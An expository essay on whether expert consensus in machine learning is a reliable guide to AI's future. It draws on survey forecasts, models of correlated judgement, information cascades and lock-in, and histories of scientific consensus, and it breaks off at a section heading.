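# Expert consensus in machine learning as a guide to the future of AI

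## What expert consensus means in machine learning, and what it is asked to predict

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Nearly all of today's AI comes from it. An expert consensus in the field is a view held by a large majority of its qualified researchers. Governments, investors and journalists often cite such views when they want to know where AI is going.

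The researchers' forecasts can be far off. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute listed the Millennium problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. AI solved one in September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". The proof has passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The question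 had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

If anything, the survey's wording makes the miss look larger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, which asked when it would be feasible for AI to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems and solve one "without more input from humans". Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in under a year if it chose to. OpenAI did something very similar. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that the company set its model on all six remaining Millennium problems on 1 September 2026, and that the agents worked for about 88 hours. Noam Brown,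 a researcher at the company, said "We didn't expect it to solve any", so even people who had access to the model that week were surprised.

One badly wrong forecast is not enough to judge how far to trust AI researchers in general. It was also not quite a failure of consensus, because a median forecast does not show that the researchers agreed. Knowing who these researchers are and what sort of question they were answering helps explain what did fail.

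### The research community

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. The biggest is NeurIPS, which began in Denver in 1987 with around 600 scientists and 90 papers. In *NeurIPS 2026*, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) count about 35,000 attendees and 7,896 main-track papers for the December 2026 conference, compared with 6,352 papers at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR, the two other major conferences. Journals, which accept papers all year round, play a smaller part than in most sciences. NeurIPS also invited 88 journal papers this year, 64 of them from a single journal, to appear alongside its own (NeurIPS, 2026).

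Many papers circulate as online preprints before any reviewer has approved them. Researchers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark lets groups in Seoul and Toronto see at once whose method did better, and it gives them the same idea of what "better" means.

Machine learning research is split between universities and companies, which affects what an expert can know. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to the United Nations University. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the dataset or the length of training for several of the most resource-intensive systems. A professor may therefore understand the methods as well as anyone and still not know how the strongest current system was built.

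For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues counted as an expert anyone who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year. They emailed 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. Industry researchers were only 61% as common in a sample of respondents as in a sample of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues found no sign that such gaps had distorted the results much, though the people working closest to the most capable systems were the most likely to be missing.

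*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) selected 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, some of whom have presumably never trained a model. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The difference between this forecast and the 2054 one is not evidence that either group of experts was wiser, because the panel contained different people and its question also counted substantial help, which is easier than solving a problem alone.

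### Consensus, majority, median and official statement

No fixed percentage marks the point where a majority becomes a consensus. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information through AI, for example by faked video, deserved substantial or extreme concern, which is a consensus on most readings. Headlines give other results the same label with less justification. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result is striking, but it shows a majority, and a bare majority can leave nearly half of a field on the other side.

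A survey can have a median even if no two respondents agree. Suppose five researchers say that a milestone will arrive in 2028, 2035, 2054, 2090 and never. The median is 2054, though only one of them gave that answer. Real surveys show some of the same spread. On the Millennium question for 2040, the middle half of the panel's experts gave answers from 30% to 81%, or from "probably not" to "very likely".

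The usual charts can hide this scatter. AI Impacts presents its results on timing as a single curve of probability against year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst makes such a curve by first fitting a continuous distribution to the few year-and-probability pairs that each person gave, then combining everyone's distributions into one. Both steps require judgement, so the curve partly reflects the analyst's choices. The band of uncertainty around the curve was thinner in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this was because a larger sample estimates the average more precisely, not because respondents' predictions had converged. Some of the widest agreement they found was that the future is uncertain. A news story that says "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047", the year when the 2023 survey's combined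 forecast reaches 50%, leaves out that uncertainty and makes the date look like something researchers agree on.

Official statements are even weaker evidence of what a field believes. When a company announces that it is building AI with general human abilities, it is stating a goal, which its engineers may privately expect to reach soon, late or never. Open letters have a similar limit. Two on AI safety drew wide attention in 2023, but the signatures show only what the signers were willing to endorse publicly, not how many others read the text and declined to sign, or never saw it.

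By these definitions the 2054 figure was a median, not a consensus, because the dates were scattered. There may still have been a consensus about the near term. Todd says almost nobody predicted the progress in mathematics, and it seems nearly everyone would have accepted "not in the next two years".

### Four things "the trajectory of AI" can mean

People who ask experts where AI is heading may be asking what current systems do, which methods will keep working, how fast capabilities will grow, or how AI will affect society. Being good at answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily help much with another.

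Researchers know present systems most directly, because they build, run and measure them. A researcher who is wrong about what a model can do may find out the same afternoon. But outsiders cannot test what a company has not released. Brown's remark also suggests that a model's design does not reveal everything the model can do, so even its makers may have to try it on a hard problem to find out.

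Predicting whether today's methods will keep working is already forecasting, though it is close to researchers' daily work. The main example is scaling, which means improving AI systems mainly by adding computing power, data and model size. A researcher who has watched some techniques stall and others improve has relevant experience, but it is limited because the leading method changes only a few times in a career. A researcher who has spent ten years on one method also has reasons to hope that it lasts.

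A forecaster can be right about the methods that drive AI progress but wrong about its pace. Todd argued in March 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training on huge amounts of data, further training by reward, longer computation when answering, and software that lets a model act as an agent. All four have kept working so far, but about half of the figures Todd forecast for the end of 2026 underestimated the pace.

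The pace of AI progress depends on factors that machine learning training barely covers, such as how much money investors will put in, how many chips factories can make and how far AI speeds up its own development. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted the study, and human researchers directed and checked it. They conclude that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell who forecasts well. They also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. This disagreement suggests that technical expertise is not enough to settle the question.

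Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", but still consider them among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and have seen how it progressed in the past. Both points seem fair. However, only 7.6% of the respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when machines would outdo people at every task. A survey of this kind mostly collects quick estimates from well-informed people, and the 2054 figure, which concerns the pace of progress, is best read that way.

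Of the things machine learning experts are asked to predict, AI's effects on society are the furthest from their own research. A system may be able to do a job for years before firms use it, and whether they do depends on law, cost, habit and trust. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and they attribute part of the disagreement among forecasters to people answering about different stages. Other professions can contribute at least as much to forecasts of social effects. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with strong forecasting records and the general public for forecasts of the American economy. An error about capabilities also doesn't always lead to an error about social effects. Most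 of the forecasters who, in Todd's account, underestimated the technology were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

### How agreement arises, and why its source is hard to see

Researchers can agree because they have all seen good evidence, but they can also agree for other reasons.

Experts agree on some things before they look at any results. A paradigm, in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's sense, is the set of methods, model problems and standards of success that a research community takes for granted. Training a large neural network and reporting its benchmark scores is close to being a paradigm in present-day machine learning. Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists, even if an alternative is better, because each new adopter makes switching harder. For example, people learn the keyboard layout that shops sell, which gives shops a reason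 to keep selling it.

In an information cascade, people reasonably ignore their own evidence and copy the choices of those before them. For example, a visitor to a strange town has read a good review of one restaurant but eats at the one next door because it is fuller. The next visitor sees an even bigger crowd there. A crowd of fifty diners may therefore reflect the opinions of only two people.

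Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a close group suppressing doubt to preserve agreement. It requires social pressure, whereas a cascade can occur among strangers who never speak to each other. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most other members believe. For example, when a lecturer asks for questions after an explanation nobody followed, every student keeps quiet because each assumes the others understood.

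One way to check forecasts is by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at the 70% level if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. This check requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are still few of those about the long-range future of AI.

Outsiders can find it very hard to tell a consensus that rests on evidence from one that does not. Imagine two fields of 1,000 researchers, in each of which 900 accept some claim. In the first field, the 900 reached it through many separate experiments of different designs. In the second, 20 people ran experiments and the other 880 read their papers. A poll would find 90% agreement in both fields. Textbooks in both present the claim with equal certainty, and students learn it in their first year. Critics are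 scarce in both, perhaps because they lost the argument or because nobody would hire them. How much weight the 90% deserves depends on how many of those judgements were independent, which the poll does not measure.

An unwarranted consensus can still be correct, since the 880 readers may have copied a correct result, and researchers who weigh good evidence carefully can still be wrong. The forecast about mathematics could have been unwarranted, or carefully reasoned and still wrong. In April 2024 the AI Index, a widely read annual review of the field, still placed AI behind people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, as Grace and colleagues note, the DeepMind system AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A researcher who answered the survey that December may have weighed both facts and judged that the gap between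 school competitions and a 90-year-old problem was still enormous. Another may have written down roughly what colleagues seemed to think, and the median would include both answers.

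## Models of when agreement among experts is informative

Most real fields fall between the two imagined earlier, in which 90% agreement rested either on many separate experiments or on the work of 20 people. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians, economists and philosophers have built simple models of how much less informative agreement becomes when people share evidence or copy one another. The size of this effect is hard to guess without calculating it.

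### Independent votes

The oldest model is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to a majority vote between two answers and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. Competence means that every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Independence means that, given the correct answer, knowing how one person voted doesn't help in guessing how another did. If both assumptions hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the chance of a correct majority approaches 100% as the group grows.

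If three voters each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). With 11 such voters, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. On average, about 61 of the 101 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes is at least about two standard deviations below average.

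By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent voters is right about 2% of the time. A large independent majority is therefore strong evidence only on questions where its members do better than a coin toss. Researchers probably do so easily when predicting whether a familiar technique will improve a familiar system, but it is much less clear that they do on questions about the 2040s.

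Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that competence and independence are also in tension. Experts owe much of their expertise to training and evidence they share with other experts. Suppose all the jurors see the same forged letter, which is convincing enough that each has only a 30% chance of reaching the right verdict. If they still deliberate alone and vote independently, given the letter, a jury of 101 is almost certain to be wrong. About 71 members would vote for the wrong verdict, and to an outsider that majority would look just like one based on good evidence.

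### Shared errors

Forecasters often give a number, such as a year or a percentage, and the usual way to combine these numbers is to average them. Suppose n people each make an estimate, their errors have the same variance v, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The correlation is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if everybody makes the same error.

The variance of the average comes from adding up n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv, then dividing by n². The result is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people to whom the group is equivalent:

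effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Statisticians have long used this formula for surveys that sample people in clusters, such as households. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) concludes more generally that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones.

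The 2023 survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent respondents would be 2,778 / 278.7, or about ten. The first hundred respondents would account for 9.2 of these, and the other 2,678 would together add less than one. *Odds Law* (2026) points out, in a discussion of committees, that the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so surveying more people would not help much. The effective number for the whole survey would be about two at a correlation of 0.5 and 97 at 0.01.

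Even light reliance on shared evidence can produce a correlation of 0.1 between forecasters' errors. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives a formula for forecasters who each combine public evidence, which everyone sees, with private evidence. If the two kinds of evidence are equally error-prone, giving the public evidence a quarter of the weight produces a correlation of exactly 0.1, and giving it half the weight produces 0.5. Machine-learning researchers read many of the same papers and watch the same benchmark scores, so a correlation well above 0.1 would be unsurprising for a question about the whole field.

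A survey of 2,778 people still measures researchers' average opinion far better than a survey of ten would. The effective number instead concerns the gap between that average opinion and the truth.

McCaul (2026) notes in *The Phases of Hierarchy* that averaging more independent inputs makes the mean more precise without shifting it, while a majority rule makes a small bias more decisive. *Odds Law* describes voters whose choices each depend on a hidden score, part of which is common to everyone. Some of the time, the common part pushes the typical voter below a 50% chance of being right, and then extra voters only make the wrong majority larger. If the common part accounts for a tenth of the variation in the scores, a jury whose members are each right 60% of the time will still be wrong about 21% of the time, however large it gets. If the voters were independent, a jury of 101 would be wrong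 2% of the time.

### Copying the people in front

People can also lose their independence by watching one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this happens even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in.

In one model, researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new method that is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each runs a private test that is right two times in three, and sees earlier researchers' choices but not their test results. A researcher whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own test.

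The first researcher has only their own test result to go on, and follows it. The second can work out that result from the first researcher's choice. The second researcher follows their own result whether it matches the first or conflicts with it, because conflicting results cancel out and the model breaks the tie in favor of the researcher's own test. So the first two choices always reveal the first two results.

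Suppose the first two researchers both adopt the method, and the third researcher's test is unfavourable. A favourable test doubles the odds that the method is better, and an unfavourable one halves them. Two favourable tests and one unfavourable one leave the odds at two to one in favour, so the third researcher also adopts the method. A favourable third test would have led to the same decision, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from the third's choice. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also adopts the method, as does everyone after that. If the first two researchers had made opposite choices, their tests would have cancelled out, leaving the third in the position of the first.

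The chance that the first two tests are both right is 4/9, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they split and the process restarts. Wrong cascades are therefore a quarter as common as right ones, and the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. By the tenth researcher a cascade has begun more than 98% of the time, and researchers who arrive after that make no difference, however many there are. Bikhchandani and colleagues use a slightly different rule, under which a researcher with balanced evidence tosses a coin. This hides some information from later researchers and raises the error rate to two in seven.

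A single researcher with one test is wrong one time in three. If 101 such researchers voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. A cascade of any length is about as accurate as such a vote among five.

A prominent first mover makes the group's consensus less reliable. If the first researcher's test is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second researcher has reason to follow the first regardless of their own result, and the cascade starts one step earlier. The whole group is then wrong about one time in three. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that everyone from the third researcher on would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second would then choose independently.

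Cascades are also easy to break, because members of even a huge crowd know that its choice rests on two tests. Publishing one more unfavourable test is enough to make the next researcher's choice depend on their own result again. Zollman (2025) notes another way out in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field. If there is some chance that a person receives evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd, groups eventually reach the right answer.

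Both points matter for science, because scientists publish their reasons as well as their choices. A researcher who reads a paper sees at least part of the evidence behind it, and a decisive experiment can come from anyone. The cascade model fits better where only the choices are visible. For example, a student picking a thesis topic can see which methods the leading laboratories have committed to, but may not have access to the internal experiments behind those choices.

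### Talking too soon

Zollman (2007) found a case in which a community of researchers becomes less reliable when its members share their results with everyone at once.

In this model, researchers choose between two methods. They know that the old one succeeds 50% of the time. The new one succeeds 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence in the new method. In every round, they run 1,000 trials of whichever method they think is better, then use Bayes's rule to update their beliefs on their own results and those of their contacts. Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher sees only their own results and those of two neighbours.

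Because the methods differ so little, the better one often has an unlucky run. In the fully connected group, everyone sees the bad results and may give up on the new method together. Evidence about the new method comes only from using it, so the mistake is then permanent. In the ring, the bad results reach only two neighbours. Somebody further round keeps using the new method, and the good results slowly spread back. The ring is right more often but takes longer.

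This result attracted a lot of attention because it suggests that scientists might do better to talk less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. They found that the ring helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data per round, and methods of nearly equal quality. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds, about 100 times as long for a gain of less than one percentage point.

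Rosenstock and colleagues also doubt the remedy, because it seems odd to protect a community by hiding data from its members when data are scarce. A field would avoid premature agreement, while still letting everyone see all the results, if some researchers stubbornly kept exploring an unpopular method or if the field required stronger evidence before dropping one. Zollman accepts in a 2025 review that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is.

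Machine learning seems to contain both kinds of problem. When thousands of people can test an idea on a small model in a day, and the idea makes a clear difference, quick communication does no harm and the resulting agreement deserves trust. But few organisations can afford to test whether a radically different design would overtake the current one at the largest scale. Each can afford few trials, and one discouraging result could put the others off. Zollman's effect appears under these conditions.

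### Credit and the spread of effort

A community can keep working on several methods without hiding information if its members want credit. The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed this idea in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose nine researchers agree that method A has a 60% chance of solving a problem and method B a 30% chance. For simplicity, assume these chances don't depend on how many people work on each method. If the researchers care only about working on the method more likely to succeed, they all choose A, and the problem has a 60% chance of being solved.

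Now suppose that each person wants the prize, and that everyone working on a successful method is equally likely to win it. If eight people are working on A, a ninth who joins them has a chance of 60%/9, or about 7%, but would have a 30% chance working alone on B. People move to B until six are on A and three are on B, when everyone has a 10% chance and nobody would gain by moving. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is now 72%, which is higher than it would be if everyone cared only about finding the truth.

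Michael Strevens extended the argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if another team finishes only a week later. Strevens argues that this rule makes sense because a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, so researchers who compete to be first are working toward roughly what society needs.

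These models assume that researchers have a fair idea of each method's chances. If all nine wrongly believed that B had no chance, nobody would work on it, whatever the prize. The models also assume that researchers are rewarded for solving the problem. A field that rewards small improvements on a common method gives its members a reason to keep working on that method.

Kitcher's example also shows why it is a mistake to infer researchers' opinions from what they work on. All nine researchers agree that A is the better bet, yet a third of them work on B, so an outsider who counted papers would think the field was divided when a poll would show it was unanimous.

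### Lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur described a different way that uniformity can arise in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because users improve it and build tools for it.

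Suppose people choose in turn between two technologies, A and B. Each person's favourite starts out worth 10 to them and the other worth 6, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to the value of the technology they adopted. While the two are close, everyone picks their favourite, and the lead shifts back and forth at random. Once A is five adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on and its lead keeps growing. On average it takes 25 adopters for one technology to get this far ahead, and which one does depends on who happened to arrive first.

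The winner can also be the worse of the two in the long run. Suppose everyone now has the same tastes, and technology A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. The first person sensibly chooses A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20, but B would be worth 34 if they had all chosen it instead.

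No one in this model holds a false belief, and the hundredth adopter would be correct to say that A is the better technology to use today. Agreement among practitioners that a method works best at present is therefore good evidence that it does, but weak evidence about how well a rival could have worked with equal funding. This difference matters in machine learning if, for instance, chips and software suit one family of methods better than others.

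Lock-in and cascades can look the same from outside but respond differently to new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when adopters benefit from each other's choices, a bandwagon becomes more robust the longer it runs, while a cascade can collapse after a little new information. If people do not change what they do after a striking result for an unfashionable method, that alone does not show they are ignoring it. They may believe the result but still think they would lose too much by switching.

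### A common AI adviser

Researchers can also become more alike by consulting the same AI system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI help with forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source. This can raise the correlation between their errors even if they never talk to each other.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) uses a simulation to study how a common adviser affects scientific research. The paper is about epistemic monocultures, fields in which almost everyone uses the same methods and the same measure of success. The simulated community has 100 research teams. Each team's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as which animal to use in a drug trial or which program to use for the analysis. In the main runs, the value of each decision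 depends on nine of the others, so many strategies are far from the best even though no single change would improve them.

In each round, a team has a 10% chance of looking at its most successful neighbour and copying it if that would help. Otherwise it either tries changing one decision within its own expertise or asks the AI, which can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. The AI gives every team the same advice, which is to make those ten decisions as the leading team in the whole community has made them. The team adopts the advice only if doing so improves its results. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared it with an otherwise identical community without the AI.

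The AI reduced diversity, meaning the number of decisions on which teams differed over the course of a run, by 25% on average. This sometimes helped. When the ten decisions covered by the AI had little to do with the other ten, and teams used the AI at low to moderate rates, the community found better strategies than it would have without the AI. When the two sets of decisions depended more on each other, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. What worked for the leading team often failed for teams that had made different choices elsewhere, and teams lost a round of exploration each time they tried useless advice.

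Less skilled teams, which could explore only five of the 20 decisions, kept a small benefit from the AI to the end. More skilled teams, which could explore 15, made quick early gains that often turned into losses because the community converged before finding the best strategies. Someone observing such a community early on would see rising success and growing agreement, and might reasonably take both as good signs.

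Fazelpour and colleagues also tested two remedies. Having the AI pass on the choices of a randomly selected team from the top tenth helped only when the problem split neatly into parts. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped under a much wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved diversity or slightly increased it. But the AI giving this tailored advice has access to every team's full strategy and perfectly predicts the effect of each change, which no real system can do.

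The simulation probably makes AI look better than it should, because its teams see at once whether a suggestion works and lose only time on bad advice. Real researchers may follow bad advice for years, especially when they asked the AI about something because they could not judge it themselves. The simulation also leaves out competition for credit, so it cannot show whether the rewards that Kitcher and Strevens describe would lead teams to pursue different approaches again.

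### Applying the models to a real field

Each model rests on assumptions that someone would have to check before using it to interpret a consensus.

| Model | Main assumption | What one would need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Jury theorem | Voters are independent and better than chance | How often individual researchers were right on similar questions |
| Correlated errors | Every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation | The errors of the same people on many questions with known answers |
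| Cascade | People see earlier choices but not the reasons for them | What people thought before they knew what others had chosen |
| Zollman's network | Only using a method produces evidence about it | Who sees whose results, how close the rival methods are, and how many trials each group can afford |
| Competition for credit | Researchers know each method's chances | The chances researchers give each method, and how many people work on it |
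| Lock-in | Each adopter makes a method more valuable to the next | The cost of switching, and how a rival performs after similar investment |
| Common AI adviser | Teams can tell at once whether advice helps | How many teams use the same system, and how much its advice depends on their other choices |

The correlation between errors would be the most useful of these figures for AI forecasts, but a single survey is not enough to estimate it. The spread of the answers shows only how much respondents differ from each other, not how much error they share. Respondents may disagree by decades and still all be too late, as most of them evidently were when the median date for solving a major mathematical problem was 2054 and AI solved one in 2026. Shared error can't be measured until the event happens, and even then one event is not enough to tell whether the forecasters habitually make the same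 error or were unlucky once. Measuring the correlation requires the same forecasters' answers to many questions whose outcomes are known.

Finding out whether people copied is easier. A survey could ask respondents for their own view before showing them anyone else's, then ask whether it rests on their own experiments, papers they have read closely, or the general opinion of colleagues. In the two imagined fields, the answers would quickly show which one relied on 20 people's experiments. People may not remember accurately why they believe something, but a rough count of separate experiments would still be more informative than the 90% figure alone.

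Lock-in is the hardest to test because the evidence needed may not exist. To know whether a neglected method would have overtaken the dominant one, somebody would have to spend comparable money and years of work on it. A small trial can mislead, as in the example with two technologies, where B looked worse than A until each had 30 adopters.

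## How shared assumptions form and change in other sciences

In the models above, researchers already agree on which methods are available and what counts as success. Real scientists pick up these shared assumptions in training, often without noticing. For almost a century, historians and sociologists have studied how this happens.

### Learning to see the same way

In the 1930s, Ludwik Fleck, a Polish-Jewish microbiologist, gave the first systematic account of how shared assumptions form and change in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, he thought people can know things only by building on what they learned from others. He called a group of people who exchange ideas a "thought collective". Through a series of understandings and misunderstandings, its members develop a "thought style", a common way of seeing and reasoning.

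Fleck argued that a collective chooses some elements of its knowledge and that others then follow regardless of what its members want, so he didn't conclude that scientists invent their facts. Chemists of his time set the atomic weight of oxygen at 16 and could have picked another number. Given that choice, the atomic weight of hydrogen was 1.008, and chemists could not change it by agreement.

Fleck's main example was the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis. Fleck wrote that the early test detected only 15–20% of known cases. Laboratory workers spent years adjusting quantities and timings until it detected 70–90%, though the theory that had led to the test was wrong. The participants later remembered their progress as fairly direct.

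A mature collective has an inner circle of specialists and an outer circle of laypeople. Fleck argued that knowledge becomes simpler and more certain as it passes from the specialists to the laypeople, because the specialists' caveats drop away. Someone outside a field therefore tends to encounter its consensus in its most confident form.

Thomas Kuhn, who had read Fleck, put training at the centre of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Physics students learn what "force" means mainly by working through problems, such as inclined planes and pendulums, rather than from a definition. They practise until a new problem looks like one they have already solved. They also learn from these model problems which questions are worth asking and what a good answer looks like. Kuhn called the work that follows "normal science", in which scientists solve puzzles within the paradigm. When a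 scientist fails to solve one, colleagues usually blame the scientist and not the theory. If important puzzles go unsolved for long enough, the field may enter a crisis, in which scientists take rival foundations seriously and may adopt a new paradigm.

Kuhn thought this commitment was useful, even if it can sound closed-minded. Researchers who don't have to defend the foundations in every paper can spend years on one precise measurement. They also notice smaller discrepancies, because they know exactly what to expect.

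Astronomy has examples of a shared assumption both helping and misleading researchers. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier trusted the theory and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within about a degree of that place. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity, published in 1915, explained the discrepancy. Le Verrier's reasoning was equally sensible both times, and a poll of astronomers would probably have shown strong support for Newton each time. But without detailed work by people committed to Newton's theory, nobody would have known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

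### How a few specialists settle a dispute

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists settle ordinary disagreements over results, which Kuhn says less about. He interviewed physicists during a dispute about gravitational waves and described it in *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium bars had picked up such waves. Several other groups built detectors, and most found nothing.

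The detectors differed, so Weber could reply that the other detectors were not good enough. To know whether a detector was good, physicists had to know whether there were gravitational waves to find, and to know that, they needed a good detector. Collins called this circle the "experimenter's regress" and argued that the experimental results alone could not break it. The physicists also had to judge whose equipment and competence to trust. Collins called the small group who did the relevant experiments and calculations the "core set". By the mid-1970s nearly all of them had rejected Weber's claim, and the rest of physics accepted their verdict.

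The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that the critics had good reasons. They had tested their detectors with artificial pulses of known energy. Weber had also reported signals that matched those from another laboratory, but a time-zone mix-up turned out to have put the two sets of recordings about four hours apart. Franklin's objection seems strong, and the gravitational waves that physicists first detected in 2015 were far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered. Still, the objection doesn't contradict Collins's description of who decided. Physics came close to the imagined field in which 20 people ran the experiments and everyone else read their papers, and its consensus was sound.

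### Who stays out of a field

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, note that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They examined more ordinary changes in small areas of biomedical research after a leading figure died early.

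They started with 12,935 eminent life scientists, of whom 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each recent paper from a dead scientist's laboratory, they used software to find closely related papers by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords. They treated each group of papers as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived, leaving out the leading scientists' own papers.

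After a scientist died, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the increase had offset the decline. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

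Direct obstruction by the stars explains little of this. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on a panel that awarded government grants, and three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous person. The increase was about 13% where the dead scientist's citation count was above the sample average, and about 4% otherwise. Surviving collaborators may also keep people out. In the most eminent stars' subfields, outsiders published about 14% more after the star's death if no close collaborator had recently sat on a grant panel, and no more than before if one had. These comparisons within the sample are correlations, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

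The effect is also less dramatic than Planck's remark suggests. The newcomers worked on the subfield's usual questions with newer ideas from elsewhere, and they rarely overturned what came before. Their total output did not grow, so they wrote these papers instead of others. A dominant scientist may help a young field by keeping it focused. But if outsiders with different ideas stay away, a poll of a subfield's members will show more agreement than a poll of everyone competent to work on its questions.

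### Why most work stays close to what is known

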